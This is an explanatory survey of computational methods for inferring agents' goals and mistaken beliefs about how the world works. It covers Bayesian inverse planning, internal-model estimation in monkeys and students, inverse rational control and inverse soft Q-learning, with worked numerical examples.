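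Putting oneself in someone else's position may not work when that person is wrong about how things work. *Necessity and Impossibility of Simulation* (1994), part of the debate about whether people understand others by using their own minds as a model, reports some agreement that this method is the only conceivable one for certain problems and impossible for others. An observer might instead reason with an explicit rule, such as "she thinks the ball will keep curving". This is much harder when the person is steering a vehicle, because her mistaken expectations affect every movement. Adults can adjust their mental simulations to the unfamiliar physics of a new video game, but they do so by playing it. Being told that somebody else believes in such a world may not produce the same adjustment.

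The observer also has to work out which false rule the person holds. In the Sally-Anne task, the marble can be in only two places, and the child saw how Sally came to be mistaken. But an observer usually hasn't seen how an adult came to have odd ideas about motion, and there are many possible rules to consider. In Smith, Battaglia and Vul's study, no single pattern of drawing accounted for more than 22% of the students.

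Experimenters face a further difficulty when observers share the misconception they are supposed to attribute to someone else. About half of the students in 1980 expected a ball from a spiral tube to keep curving, and one of them could correctly predict where another would put a net to catch it without considering her beliefs at all. A proper test would need observers who know that the ball goes straight. They would watch a player put her net where a curving ball would go, and say what she was trying to do. If they answered that she wanted the net there, they would be making the same error as the child who thought Sally wanted to look in the basket. If they answered that she wanted to catch the ball, the experimenter could ask where she would put the net for a tube that bends the other way, to check that they had attributed a false rule to her and not just poor aim.

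## Bayesian inverse planning: inferring goals and beliefs about the state (2009 to 2017)

An observer who looks at where a player has put her net and says what she was trying to catch is reasoning backwards, from an action to the desire behind it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, proposed a way to calculate the answer, and four years later Baker and colleagues tested a fuller version against people's judgements. Their method, inverse planning, starts with a planner, a procedure that takes a goal and works out how likely each action would be for somebody pursuing it. Bayes' rule then runs the planner in reverse:

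P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The first factor on the right comes from the planner and the rule of noisily rational choice. The second is how probable the goal was before the agent moved.

Suppose someone can go round a wall or through a gap in it. Going round is 1 unit shorter than using the gap if the person is heading for goal A, and 1 unit longer if they are heading for goal B. Under the choice rule, a person heading for A goes round 73% of the time and a person heading for B 27% of the time. An observer who thought the two goals equally likely should favour A by 2.7 to 1 after seeing the person go round.

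### Goals in a maze

The 2009 experiments used short films of a dot moving through a maze of 17 by 9 squares. In the first experiment, 16 participants learned that the dots were aliens heading for one of three marked goals and could not pass through walls. The film paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. When a dot went around a wall that had a gap in it, participants rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B, even though the dot's latest moves were equally consistent with both goals.

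The fit depended on what the model assumed about goals. Correlation with people's ratings was 0.82 for a model with one fixed goal and 0.97 for a model in which the goal could occasionally change. A rule of thumb that used only the dot's latest move reached 0.96, so most of the films did little to distinguish planning from a much simpler method. The gap was a little wider when 16 other people saw a whole path and judged the alien's goal at an earlier point (0.95 for the changing-goal model and 0.91 for the rule of thumb).

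In a third experiment, 23 people watched an alien make several journeys and predicted its route from a new starting place. If it had repeatedly detoured through the same square, they expected it to do so again. A model with subgoals, which are places the agent wants to visit on the way, correlated with their predictions at 0.96. Baker and colleagues note that enough subgoals can explain any path, and that Bayesian inference limits this by giving complicated goals a lower prior probability. But repeated detours outweigh that penalty, so the model would infer that the frightened walker wants to visit the long path.

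### What the agent can see

The agents in these films knew the whole maze. Tauber and Steyvers (2011), in *Using Inverse Planning and Theory of Mind for Social Goal Inference*, dropped that assumption. They showed 28 students 128 animations of two triangles and a piece of loot, and asked whether the moving triangle was the cop or the robber. When it moved towards the other triangle with a clear view of it, the students overwhelmingly said "cop". When a closed door stood between the two, they were unsure, because the moving triangle might not have known the other was there. Models that tracked what the triangle had seen fitted the students' answers better than a model in which the observer assumes that everyone knows what the observer knows.

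Tauber and Steyvers kept the planning simple by reducing each film to a single choice. In the same year, *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, combined beliefs with full planning. The 2017 study of the student and the food trucks developed that model further.

### The food-truck model

When the student leaves his office, he can see the Korean truck in the near parking spot. A building hides the far spot, which may hold the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. The observer sees the whole campus and the student's path, but not his tastes, his beliefs or what he notices. Baker and colleagues model the student in three steps.

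1. He perceives whatever lies in his line of sight, in all directions. This gives the percept o.
2. He updates his belief about the trucks from b₀ to b₁, using the rule for belief states.
3. He chooses an action a by noisily rational planning, given b₁ and his desires R. Each truck has its own reward, and each step has a small cost.

For a single step, the observer's conclusion is

P(b₀, b₁, R, o, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, R) × P(b₁ | o, b₀) × P(o | s) × P(b₀, R, s)

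From right to left, the factors are the observer's prior over beliefs, desires and situations, then the agent's perception, belief updating and planning. For a whole path, the calculation repeats at every step, starting from the belief reached in the previous step. The prior is roughly uniform over a grid of possible rewards and initial beliefs. In later work such as *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025), the candidate beliefs are statements in natural language.

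The dynamics T enter this formula twice, first in the belief update and again in planning, where the student uses them to work out where each action leads and what he will see when he gets there:

Q(b,a) = Σ b(s) R(s,a) + γ Σ P(o|b,a) V(b')

where P(o|b,a) = Σ O(o|s',a) Σ T(s'|s,a) b(s)

Here b' is the student's belief after doing a and seeing o. The second term in Q gives looking a value of its own, because if he learns which truck is round the corner, he can choose better afterwards.

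### One scene worked through

Suppose the student walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and eats at the Korean one. Let his favourite food be worth 10, his second choice 6 and his last 2. The near truck is 1 step away, and the corner from which he can see the far spot is 2 steps away. From the corner, the far truck is 1 step further on and the near truck is 3 steps back.

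A student might rank Mexican first, Korean second and Lebanese third, and believe with probability 0.8 that the Mexican truck is in the far spot. Going straight to the Korean truck is worth 6 − 1 = 5. Going round subtracts 2, then yields 10 − 1 = 9 if the Mexican truck is there and 6 − 3 = 3 if he has to come back, so it is worth −2 + 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.8. He therefore goes round with probability 0.69. If he then sees the Lebanese truck, turning back is worth 3 and eating there is worth 1, so he turns back with probability 0.88. The probability of the whole path is about 0.69 × 0.88 = 0.61.

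An observer can do the same sum for all six rankings, combined with three initial beliefs that each give 0.8 to one possibility for the far spot and 0.1 to each of the others. These are the main cases:

| Ranking | What he expects in the far spot | Goes round | Turns back | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican, Korean, Lebanese | Mexican | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Mexican, Korean, Lebanese | Lebanese or nothing | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
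| Korean, Mexican, Lebanese | any | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Korean, Lebanese, Mexican | any | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Lebanese, Korean, Mexican | Lebanese | 0.69 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Mexican, Lebanese, Korean | Mexican | 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

If all 18 combinations start out equally likely, the observer ends up 86% sure that the student likes Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and 83% sure that the student expected the Mexican truck, which is not on campus.

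If an observer assumes that the student knew about the Lebanese truck all along, no ranking gives his path a probability above 0.02. The best explanation is then that he likes Korean food most (63%) and took the detour by accident.

### How well the model matched people

Baker and colleagues tested the model on 16 people, who each rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had first believed about the far spot. The analysis covers 73 scenes. In the scene above, participants also judged that he liked Mexican best and Lebanese least, and that he had expected the Mexican truck at the far spot.

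In a second experiment, participants knew which of three food carts an agent preferred and had to use the agent's search to work out where the carts stood. The 176 people recruited online each made 114 judgements.

The researchers compared the full model with two reduced versions and a rule of thumb. The first reduced version assumes that the agent knows the true state of the world, and the second assumes that walking takes no effort. The rule of thumb maps the agent's movements directly onto ratings, with weights fitted to the data. The table shows how well each correlates with human judgements.

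| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows the true state | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement rule of thumb | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing false beliefs from the model also made its account of desires worse. This is the best evidence here that people infer beliefs and desires together, with each constraining the other.

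Some of the other figures are less impressive than they look. The rule of thumb matched belief judgements about as well as the full model, though its predictions fell into two clusters and it needed new weights for each experiment. The 73 scenes also belong to only seven types, such as "checks the far spot and comes back". The model captured differences in desire ratings between these types, but once the researchers controlled for type, its predictions for individual scenes had no detectable relation to people's ratings of desires (a partial correlation of 0.07) and a modest one to their ratings of beliefs (0.28).

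The researchers also left out five scenes that did not fit the assumption that the agent is rational. The agent's path in such a scene could lead an observer to suspect that the agent has a false belief about how the world works.

All these correlations measure agreement with human observers, not accuracy. The student is a triangle on a screen, so there is no fact about which food he likes. Baker and colleagues accept that people may expect others to act more rationally than those others actually do. If so, a model could match human judgements closely and still be wrong about the person observed.

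### Ignorance and temptation

People also fail to get what they want because they give in to temptation. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, added temptation to inverse planning alongside false beliefs. Their agents discount hyperbolically, so a reward after a delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its immediate value, where k sets how impatient the agent is. Such an agent may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

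Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 6 and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10. When the doughnut is 3 steps away and the café is 5 steps away, the doughnut counts for 6/4 = 1.5 and the café for 10/6 = 1.67, so the agent sets out for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut counts for 6 and the café, still 2 steps away, for 10/3 = 3.3.

Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent who face this problem. A naive agent expects her preferences to stay the same, so she walks past the doughnut shop on the way to the café and gives in. A sophisticated agent foresees that she would give in and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The observer jointly infers the agent's beliefs about the state, her rewards, her type (naive, sophisticated or free of the bias), her impatience and how random her choices are.

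In the first of three comparisons with human judgement, 120 people rated explanations of the two routes. They already had evidence that the agent preferred the café and knew that her beliefs were accurate. They rated giving in to temptation highest as an explanation of the first route, and avoiding temptation highest for the second.

For the second comparison, 71 people wrote their own explanations without any such background. A false belief was now also a possible explanation, since the agent on the longer route might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The model's three leading explanations for each route were the same as the participants', and false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation in both sets of results.

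The third comparison bears most directly on inferring desires. Fifty people saw an agent eat doughnuts twice and go to the café once, by the route that avoids temptation. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of the participants thought it did. With a margin of error of 7 points, that percentage is indistinguishable from an even split. The result still suggests that many people did not simply count the visits, which would have favoured the doughnuts.

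Evans and colleagues call for alternatives to human judgement as the standard for evaluating such methods. Their example of a smoker who wishes to quit shows why the standard matters, because a model could correctly predict every cigarette he smokes and still be wrong about what he values.

### One set of dynamics for everyone

All these models assume that the observer and the agent have the same T, and that it is the real one. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2009 discussion. They gave the models the rules of movement but had not told the participants those rules. They thought it plausible that people assume actions have their intended effects, and recommended testing that assumption. They cite the 1980 study of balls leaving curved tubes, but only as an example of a mental model that is simpler than the world.

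The 2017 model also uses fixed rules for how agents move. Tauber and Steyvers vary what the observer thinks the agent can see, including a version in which agents see through doors. This changes the observation rule O but not the effects of actions.

The naive agent of Evans and colleagues comes closest to an exception. T is not among the five things their observer infers, and the agent knows where each step leads. But to predict where she will be two steps from now, she needs both T and a forecast of her own next choice. Her forecast is wrong, so she expects to reach the café by a street that will instead lead her to a doughnut. The participants who explained her route by temptation were attributing to her a mistaken prediction about the consequences of an action. They had probably made the same mistake themselves, which may make it much easier to attribute than a belief in impetus.

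Sharing T is a choice by the modellers, and the mathematics does not require it. The 2009 paper defines the decision process as the agent's own model of its environment, which could be wrong. To separate the two, write T_A for the agent's internal dynamics model and T_W for the real dynamics. An observer who sees a path x then has

P(b₀, R, T_A | x) ∝ P(x | b₀, R, T_A, T_W) × P(b₀, R, T_A)

Setting T_A equal to T_W gives back the food-truck model. Estimators published from 2013 onwards leave T_A free.

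A change to the lunch scene shows how assuming a shared T can mislead an observer. The Lebanese truck, the student's favourite, is now in the near spot, in full view. It is almost noon, and he wrongly believes that trucks always change spots at noon, so he sets off round the building to meet it. Under his own dynamics, going round is worth 10 − 3 = 7, while walking to the near spot first and then following the truck is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so he goes round with probability 0.88. An observer who assumes the student knows that trucks stay put gives that choice a probability of 0.02 for anyone who likes Lebanese food best. Using the same 18 combinations as before, relabelled for the new scene, that observer is 98% sure that the student prefers some other truck and hopes to find it round the corner.

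## Estimating a mistaken internal model when the goal is known (2013 to 2020)

An observer who already knows what someone wants can treat an odd choice as evidence about how that person thinks the world works. With the reward function R fixed and the state in plain view, Bayes' rule gives

P(T_A | x) ∝ P(x | R, T_A, T_W) × P(T_A)

where T_A is again the agent's internal dynamics model and T_W the real dynamics.

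Suppose an observer knows how much the frightened walker values the goal, the two paths and avoiding a slip, but not how likely the walker thinks a slip is. The observer starts by treating 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 as equally likely values for the walker's estimate. After one detour, the observer assigns a probability of 61% to 0.5 and 31% to 0.2. After five detours, the probability of 0.5 rises to 97%. But if the observer also includes 0.9 as a possible value, 0.5 and 0.9 are almost equally likely after five detours, because a walker with either belief nearly always takes the long path. The observer learns that the fear is strong enough to cause the detour, but learns little about how strong it is.

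All of this depends on the observer being right about the goal. An observer who takes the desires as known will attribute all odd behavior to beliefs, and will conclude that a walker who enjoys long walks is afraid of edges. Researchers in three fields accepted that risk, mostly because the goals of their tasks were hard to mistake.

### A cursor steered by neurons

A brain-machine interface records neural activity and translates it into movements of a device. In *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration*, Golub, Chase and Yu (2013) pointed out that much work on control assumes the controller knows the device perfectly, though an animal may not. They fitted an internal model to recordings from a monkey steering a cursor this way, and it explained the neural signals significantly better than the device's actual dynamics did. In *Internal models for interpreting neural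 population activity during sensorimotor control*, Golub, Yu and Chase (2015) extended the method and applied it to two monkeys.

The interface suits this purpose because the experimenters choose the real dynamics themselves. Each monkey had electrodes in its motor cortex that picked up, on average, 26 units in one animal and 39 in the other, a unit being a single neuron or a small cluster. Every 33 milliseconds the computer set the cursor's velocity:

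v_t = B u_t + b

Here u_t contains the recent spike counts of all the units, and B determines how hard and in which direction each unit pushes the cursor. A target appeared at one of 16 places on a circle, and the monkey received water for reaching it and holding the cursor there. Both monkeys succeeded nearly every time, usually within a second, although some cursor paths were roundabout.

The monkeys' brains took 100 to 133 milliseconds to respond to what was on the screen. Even so, their commands pointed closest to the target when Golub and colleagues drew them from the cursor's current position, which the monkeys had not yet had time to react to. The monkeys were apparently predicting where the cursor had got to, and for that they needed an internal model. Golub and colleagues gave it the same linear form as the device, plus Gaussian noise:

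ṽ_k = Ã ṽ_(k−1) + B̃ u_k + b̃ + noise

p̃_k = p̃_(k−1) + ṽ_(k−1) Δ

The tildes mark the monkey's version of each quantity. B̃ is how the monkey expects each unit to push, Ã is how it expects motion to carry over from one step to the next, and Δ is the length of a step. Starting from the last position it has seen, the monkey runs these equations forward to the present and then aims straight at the target G:

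G = p̃_t + α_t ṽ_t + noise

The multiplier α_t can be any number from zero up, so the model assumes a direction of aim but no particular speed.

Nobody can observe the monkey's predictions or its parameters, and estimating either would be easier if one knew the other. Expectation maximisation therefore alternates between the two. It starts with a guess at the parameters and works out which predictions the monkey probably made, given that they should follow the equations and point at the target. It then picks the parameters that best fit those predictions and repeats the cycle, typically 5,000 times in this study.

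An example with only two neurons shows why neural recordings help. Suppose the cursor moves along a line at speed u₁ + u₂ − 10, while the monkey believes the speed is 1.5u₁ + 0.5u₂ − 10. If the neurons fire 8 and 2 times, the monkey expects the cursor to move right at speed 3. If they fire 2 and 8 times, the monkey expects it to move left at speed 3. The cursor stands still in both cases, so someone watching only the cursor can't tell them apart.

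Golub and colleagues tested the fitted models on trials not used in the fitting. Mismatch between the internal model and the device explained about 65% of the cursor's errors in direction, 70% for one monkey and 59% for the other. In many trials where the cursor took a roundabout path, the monkeys' commands would have sent it straight to the target if the device had worked as they expected. Some of the 65% comes from smoothing over time. A version that used only current neural activity explained 54% of the errors in the unsmoothed commands for the first monkey and 46% for the second.

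Golub and colleagues tested whether the fitted model was only filtering noise out of the neural signals. They simulated monkeys that knew the device perfectly but had the noise found in the real recordings. For these simulated monkeys, the fitted model gave larger errors than the real device, the opposite of what the recordings showed. Better evidence comes from 36 experiments in which they changed how some or all of one monkey's units pushed the cursor. The model, refitted over a moving window of 48 trials, drifted towards the new device, then back after they restored the old one, as a belief about the device should.

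Without such a change, the mismatch persisted. The monkeys already reached nearly every target, and Golub and colleagues suggest that this left them too little pressure to improve their internal model. Some false beliefs about dynamics may last for this reason.

The method failed when Golub and colleagues gave it the cursor's velocities instead of the neural activity. It could then only rotate and rescale the actual movements, which did not reduce the errors much. Most observers of people also see only actions, not the neural commands behind them, so they need tasks in which different misunderstandings lead to visibly different actions.

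### What a learner's moves reveal

Teachers often work out a pupil's misunderstanding by watching the pupil attempt a problem. Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths (2012), in *Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions*, turned this into a calculation for games and exercises with a stated goal. The designer writes down a set of candidate transition models, each a different idea of what the actions do. For each candidate T the program plans as a learner with that belief would, and scores the learner's moves a₁ to a_n in states s₁ to s_n:

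P(a₁, …, a_n | s₁, …, s_n, T) = Π P(a_i | s_i, T)

Each factor comes from the noisily rational choice rule, with Q computed from T. Multiplying the score by a prior, which can reflect how common each misconception is, gives the probability that the learner holds that misconception.

They first used the method on a game about cell biology in which the player is a microbe and buys mitochondria and chloroplasts to survive each level. They modelled the level that introduces sunlight. The candidate beliefs differed in how many of each part the student thought best. A student who stops buying mitochondria at three and starts the level, for example, probably believes that three is about right. The data came from 127 students at seven schools, who also took a written test afterwards. The inferred beliefs about both mitochondria and chloroplasts were significantly related to ability on the test. Ability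 was highest among students whose inferred ideal was a moderate number of each, as expected, because a microbe in the game needs both but wastes resources on a surplus.

This shows that the inferred beliefs track understanding of the subject, but the test had no question about how many mitochondria students thought best. A second experiment compared inferred beliefs with stated ones. Twenty-five people learned to fly a spaceship with buttons. Each button either usually moved the ship in one direction or moved it at random. Six times, each participant entered a series of presses to bring the ship to a given place, and could use a menu to state what they thought each button did. The program's best guess of what participants believed about the buttons they had used matched their stated beliefs in 73% of the flight plans. When the presses fitted several beliefs equally well, the program tended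 to spread its probability over them.

Comparing the model's estimates with stated beliefs is a stricter test than the food-truck study, because the student in that study had no real beliefs. What people say about physics can differ from how they act, as the pendulum drawings showed, but that is less likely here because the spaceship's controls were new to everyone and participants planned with them deliberately. The longer article, *Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions* (2015), reports two laboratory experiments in which the model recovered beliefs about as accurately as human observers did. It also shows the model being used to give feedback while a learner is still working.

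In both tasks, the program assumes that the learner is trying to win. If a student buys a huge number of chloroplasts just to see what happens, the program will infer that she believes a huge number is best.

Rafferty and Griffiths (2014), in *Diagnosing Algebra Understanding via Inverse Planning*, applied the idea to equations that students solve step by step in any way they like. One can treat the current equation as the state and the next manipulation as the action. A student who multiplies out 3(2 + 5x) as 6 + 5x is wrong about the result of an action. Given 3(2 + 5x) = 21, this student will arrive at x = 3 when the answer is 1. The line 6 + 5x = 21 shows which mistake the student made, which the final answer alone does not.

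Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths, in *Using Inverse Planning for Personalized Feedback*, give this example of a wrong rule, along with adding 1 and 3x to get 4x. They distinguish such rules from arithmetic errors, such as turning −3 + 5 into −2. The program estimates a student's skills from the equations and uses the estimate to choose feedback. This can help only a student who is weak at some skills and good at others, since a student who is weak at everything could start anywhere.

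### Foragers with the wrong rates

The learners in these tasks could see the state of the game. An animal looking for food usually can't see whether there is any, so it also needs beliefs about the state, which it forms using the dynamics it assumes. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, treat the animal as planning optimally for a partially observable task that may differ from the real one, and estimate that assumed task from the animal's actions.

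The test case was a simulated agent with two feeding boxes. Food appears and disappears in each box at random, at fixed rates, and a coloured light gives an unreliable hint about whether food is inside. The agent can travel between the boxes, rest in the middle, or press a button that opens a box. Food adds 1 to the agent's reward and resting in the middle adds 0.2, while each press subtracts 0.3 and each step of travel subtracts 0.2. In the first box, food appears with probability 0.15 per step and disappears with probability 0.05, but the agent assumes these probabilities are 0.20 and 0.10.

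If g is the probability of appearing and d the probability of disappearing, the agent's belief b that the box holds food changes at each step, before it looks at the light, to

b' = b(1 − d) + (1 − b)g

After the agent opens a box, it knows that nothing is left inside, so b starts again from zero. The two sets of rates then lead to different beliefs:

| Steps since the box was emptied | Chance of food at the real rates | Chance of food at the agent's rates |
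|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

If only the immediate payoff counts, a press is worthwhile once the chance of food exceeds 0.3. The agent believes this happens after two steps, while a well-informed forager would wait for three. The agent overestimates the chance of food in the box at first and slightly underestimates it later.

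Wu and colleagues recover the agent's assumptions by expectation maximisation. They know which colours and rewards the agent saw and what it did, but not what it believed. The algorithm sorts possible beliefs into a limited number of bins and, given a guess at the parameters, computes how probable each belief was at each moment. It then adjusts the parameters to make the agent's actions and changes of belief more probable. This would be difficult if the agent always took the best action, because a slight change in the parameters would either leave a choice as it was or flip it. Wu and colleagues therefore assume noisily rational choice, so that the probabilities change smoothly and the algorithm can follow their gradient, though it may reach only a local maximum.

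The costs of pressing and travelling were also unknown, so this method is given only part of the goal. From 5,000 time steps the algorithm recovered parameters close to the agent's own, and the remaining errors offset each other. The fitted model had food appearing more often and disappearing less often than the agent assumed, which alone would predict more presses, but it also had a higher cost of pressing. A second simulated agent built from the fitted parameters chose actions about as often as the first, spent about as long in each place and left similar gaps between presses.

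Wu and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to limited data and expect more data to shrink it. But a reluctance to press and a low expectation of finding food can both keep an agent from pressing. When an observer estimates wants and dynamics together, errors in one can therefore hide errors in the other, and more data may not always fix this.

### One network for many mistaken controllers

The foraging method depends on a small number of places, actions and belief bins. Steering through open space has no such natural divisions, and solving the planning problem separately for each candidate set of assumptions would take too long. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) do the planning in advance for all the candidates together.

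Their simulated agent catches "fireflies" in a virtual landscape, a task that neuroscientists already use in experiments. A target flashes briefly on the ground, and the agent earns a reward if it stops close enough to where the target was. There are no landmarks, so the agent must use the apparent motion of the ground to judge how far it has travelled.

Kwon and colleagues first train a neural network to control the agent. Its inputs are the agent's current belief about its position and a list of parameters, θ, that describes the assumed dynamics, the noise in the senses and the rewards. Each training run uses a new θ, which governs both the simulated world and how the agent updates its beliefs. The extended Kalman filter, a standard tracking method, reduces the belief to a best estimate and its uncertainty. After enough training, the network contains a near-optimal controller for any θ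 in the training range, which is why they call it an ensemble.

They can then look for the θ that best explains another agent's behaviour. Unlike Wu and colleagues, they do not know what the agent perceived, since the noise is inside its own senses. So the algorithm takes a trial value of θ, draws 50 possible histories of perceptions and beliefs that fit the observed movements, and moves θ in the direction that raises

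Σ [ln O(o_t | s_t; θ) + ln π(a_t | b_t; θ)]

summed over time steps and histories. The first term asks whether the agent would have perceived o_t in state s_t, and the second whether a controller with those assumptions and that belief would have acted as the agent did. The real dynamics drop out of the calculation, because the experimenter knows them and they don't depend on θ.

With 500 fireflies and 5 to 15 time steps for each, the estimates closely matched the agent's true parameters. Kwon and colleagues consider that amount of data realistic, because subjects in the actual experiments repeat the task hundreds of times.

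Both papers on inverse rational control tested the method on simulated agents and present real animals as the next step. Simulation is the right first test because the agent's true assumptions are known, but it is also an easy test because the agent plans exactly as the method assumes. A real monkey may plan differently, and nobody can look up its true parameters afterwards. An experimenter could still check whether the fitted assumptions shift in the right direction when the task changes, as Golub and colleagues did with the cursor.

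### What each method takes for granted

| Method | What the observer must know | Errors about dynamics it can represent | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal model estimation (Golub and colleagues) | the target, that the monkey aims straight at it, the neural commands | any linear misreading of how commands move the cursor | two monkeys |
| Diagnosis of learners (Rafferty and colleagues) | the goal, a list of possible misunderstandings | those on the list | 127 students and 25 participants in a laboratory |
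| Inverse rational control, foraging (Wu and colleagues) | the structure of the task, what the agent saw | wrong rates and wrong reliability of the coloured light | a simulated agent |
| Inverse rational control, steering (Kwon and colleagues) | the structure of the task, the form of its physics | wrong values for the physical parameters | simulated agents |

These differences affect how well each method can represent the belief that a ball keeps curving after it leaves a curved tube. The matrix Ã could represent it in part, as a slight rotation of the velocity at each step. But people who hold the belief expect a ball from a straight tube to go straight, and a fixed matrix would bend both paths. Rafferty and colleagues' method can represent the belief exactly if it is on the list of candidates. Otherwise, the program will assign its probability to the closest listed belief or treat the errors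 as noise. Inverse rational control would need a parameter for the curve, which the experimenter must also supply. Wu and colleagues say that their method can also test for mistakes about structure, such as a superstition that two independent food sources rise and fall together, provided that the family of models includes them.

Each method also holds the internal model fixed over the stretch of behaviour it is fitted to, but people's internal models may change during that time. *Simplified internal models in human control of complex objects* describes studies in which people reached for targets against an artificial force and learned to cancel it out within a single experiment. A model fitted to the whole session would average early and late behaviour and describe neither accurately. Golub and colleagues' moving window addresses this by using only the latest 48 trials, which leaves less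 data for each estimate.

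## Inverse soft Q-learning and the Lunar Lander study (2018)

Most methods for estimating a person's mistaken internal model rely on a simplification, such as linear dynamics or a short list of possible misunderstandings. Reddy and colleagues wanted a method that could work without these simplifications and also help an observer infer an unknown goal. The observer first watches a person do tasks with known goals and estimates the dynamics the person assumes when planning. The observer then uses those dynamics to infer what the person wants in a new task.

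Ordinary methods for learning dynamics use records of a state, an action and the state that followed, so they recover the real dynamics. A person who is wrong about the dynamics expects a different next state, and the records don't include that expectation. The observer has to infer it from the actions the person chooses.

### From choices back to dynamics

Reddy and colleagues call their method inverse soft Q-learning. It assumes noisily rational choice and a Q that satisfies the soft Bellman equation:

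Q(s,a) = Σ T(s'|s,a) [R(s,a,s') + γ V(s')]

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a))

The first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. V is "soft" because it depends on every available action, not just the best one. For example, if two actions are worth 8 and 4, V is 8.02, and if both are worth 4, V is 4.69.

T determines Q, and Q determines how likely each action is. An observer can also reason in the other direction, from actions to T. In the frightened walker example, suppose the observer knows the rewards and sees the walker take the short path on 12 trips out of 100. Under the choice rule, the short path must be worth about 2 points less to the walker than the long path, which is worth 4. Since the short path is worth 8 − 20p, where p is the probability of a slip, the walker must believe that p is about 0.3.

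In a larger task, the value of each action depends on the values of all the states that may follow, and the observer would have to solve the planning problem again for every candidate T. Reddy and colleagues avoid this by treating Q and T as separate unknowns and adjusting both at once. For each training task i, they define the Bellman error, which measures how far Q_i is from the values that T implies:

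δ_i(s,a) = Q_i(s,a) − Σ T(s'|s,a) [R_i(s,a,s') + γ V_i(s')]

They then minimise

−Σ log π_i(a|s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ_i(s,a)²

The first term covers every action the person took, and shrinks as Q makes those actions more probable. The second covers all states and actions in all tasks, and penalises Q-values that are inconsistent with planning under T. The constant ρ sets the penalty's weight. When the states are continuous, the method computes the Bellman error only at a random sample of them, and assumes that the person expects only one outcome from each action.

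The penalty enforces the link between T and Q only approximately. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that values with a small Bellman error can still imply poor choices. Some errors don't affect choices. For example, if γ is 0.99, adding 10 to every value changes the Bellman error by only 0.1 and leaves the differences between the actions' values unchanged. But if the error distorts those differences, Q can match the person's actions while T is wrong.

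### Why one task is not enough

Reddy and colleagues point out that if the observer has watched someone navigate to only one target, the fitted dynamics may always predict the best possible next state, such as the target itself. In one such solution, whichever button the person pressed leads straight to the target and the other buttons do not. The observer can then explain every press without learning anything about what the person really expected.

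More tasks help because the person's beliefs about the buttons stay the same when the target changes. Someone who believed that "left" jumped to the first target would have no reason to press it when heading for the opposite corner.

Rawat and Rust count unknowns to show why behaviour alone cannot identify everything that produces it, and the same kind of count works here. In a grid of 49 squares with four buttons, one task gives at most three independent choice probabilities per square, or 147 numbers. An unrestricted table of dynamics has 9,408 unknowns, because each of the 196 combinations of square and button could lead to any of the 49 squares and so has 48 independent probabilities. Even 49 tasks, one for each possible target, give only 7,203 numbers, so an observer needs some further assumption to recover the whole table.

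Reddy and colleagues offer one that they call the action intent prior. It assumes that the person expects each action to do something that some action really can do:

T_A(s'|s,a) = Σ T_W(s'|s,a_int) f(a_int|s,a)

f(a_int|s,a) is the probability that a person who takes action a in state s is trying to achieve what a_int really does. If someone presses "left" expecting to move down, f assigns probability 1 to "down". This reduces the unknowns in the grid to 588, as many numbers as four tasks can supply.

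The prior also rules out some mistakes an observer might want to find. For example, the frightened walker expects to slip, but no action on that path leads to a slip, so the prior excludes that belief.

### Scrambled buttons and missing inertia

Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users, whose internal dynamics they knew. In a 7 by 7 grid, one simulated user was wrong about what the buttons did in the same way everywhere, while another was wrong in a different way in each square. Both otherwise acted sensibly. The researchers recorded 1,000 attempts per training task and varied the number of tasks from 1 to 49.

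The estimates improved with more tasks and were much better when the user's confusion was the same everywhere. The action intent prior helped in that case but had mixed effects when the confusion varied from square to square. The score measured how well the fitted dynamics predicted the next square the user expected, which is easier than recovering every probability in the table.

The next simulated user steered a point mass towards a target inside a square 1 unit wide. Each key press really changed the mass's velocity by 0.01, but the user believed that it changed the position and that the mass had no inertia. After 1,000 attempts at each of 49 targets, the method recovered the user's beliefs:

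| Effect on the next step | Real value | Recovered belief |
|---|---|---|
| Current velocity changes the position | 1 | 1 |
| Current velocity carries over | 1 | 0 |
| A key press changes the position directly | 0 | 1 |
| A key press changes the velocity | 1 | 0 |

This user would badly misjudge how to stop. Ten presses to the right from rest bring the mass to a velocity of 0.1 per step. Stopping it then takes ten presses to the left, during which it travels another 0.55, over half the width of the square. According to the recovered beliefs, it should stop after one more step. The simulated user kept circling the target or flew out of bounds.

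The third simulation tested whether the estimated dynamics help an observer infer what someone wants. It used the grid again, with the same confusion in every square. Reddy and colleagues scored each method by how much true reward a new agent earned when it planned to maximize the inferred rewards.

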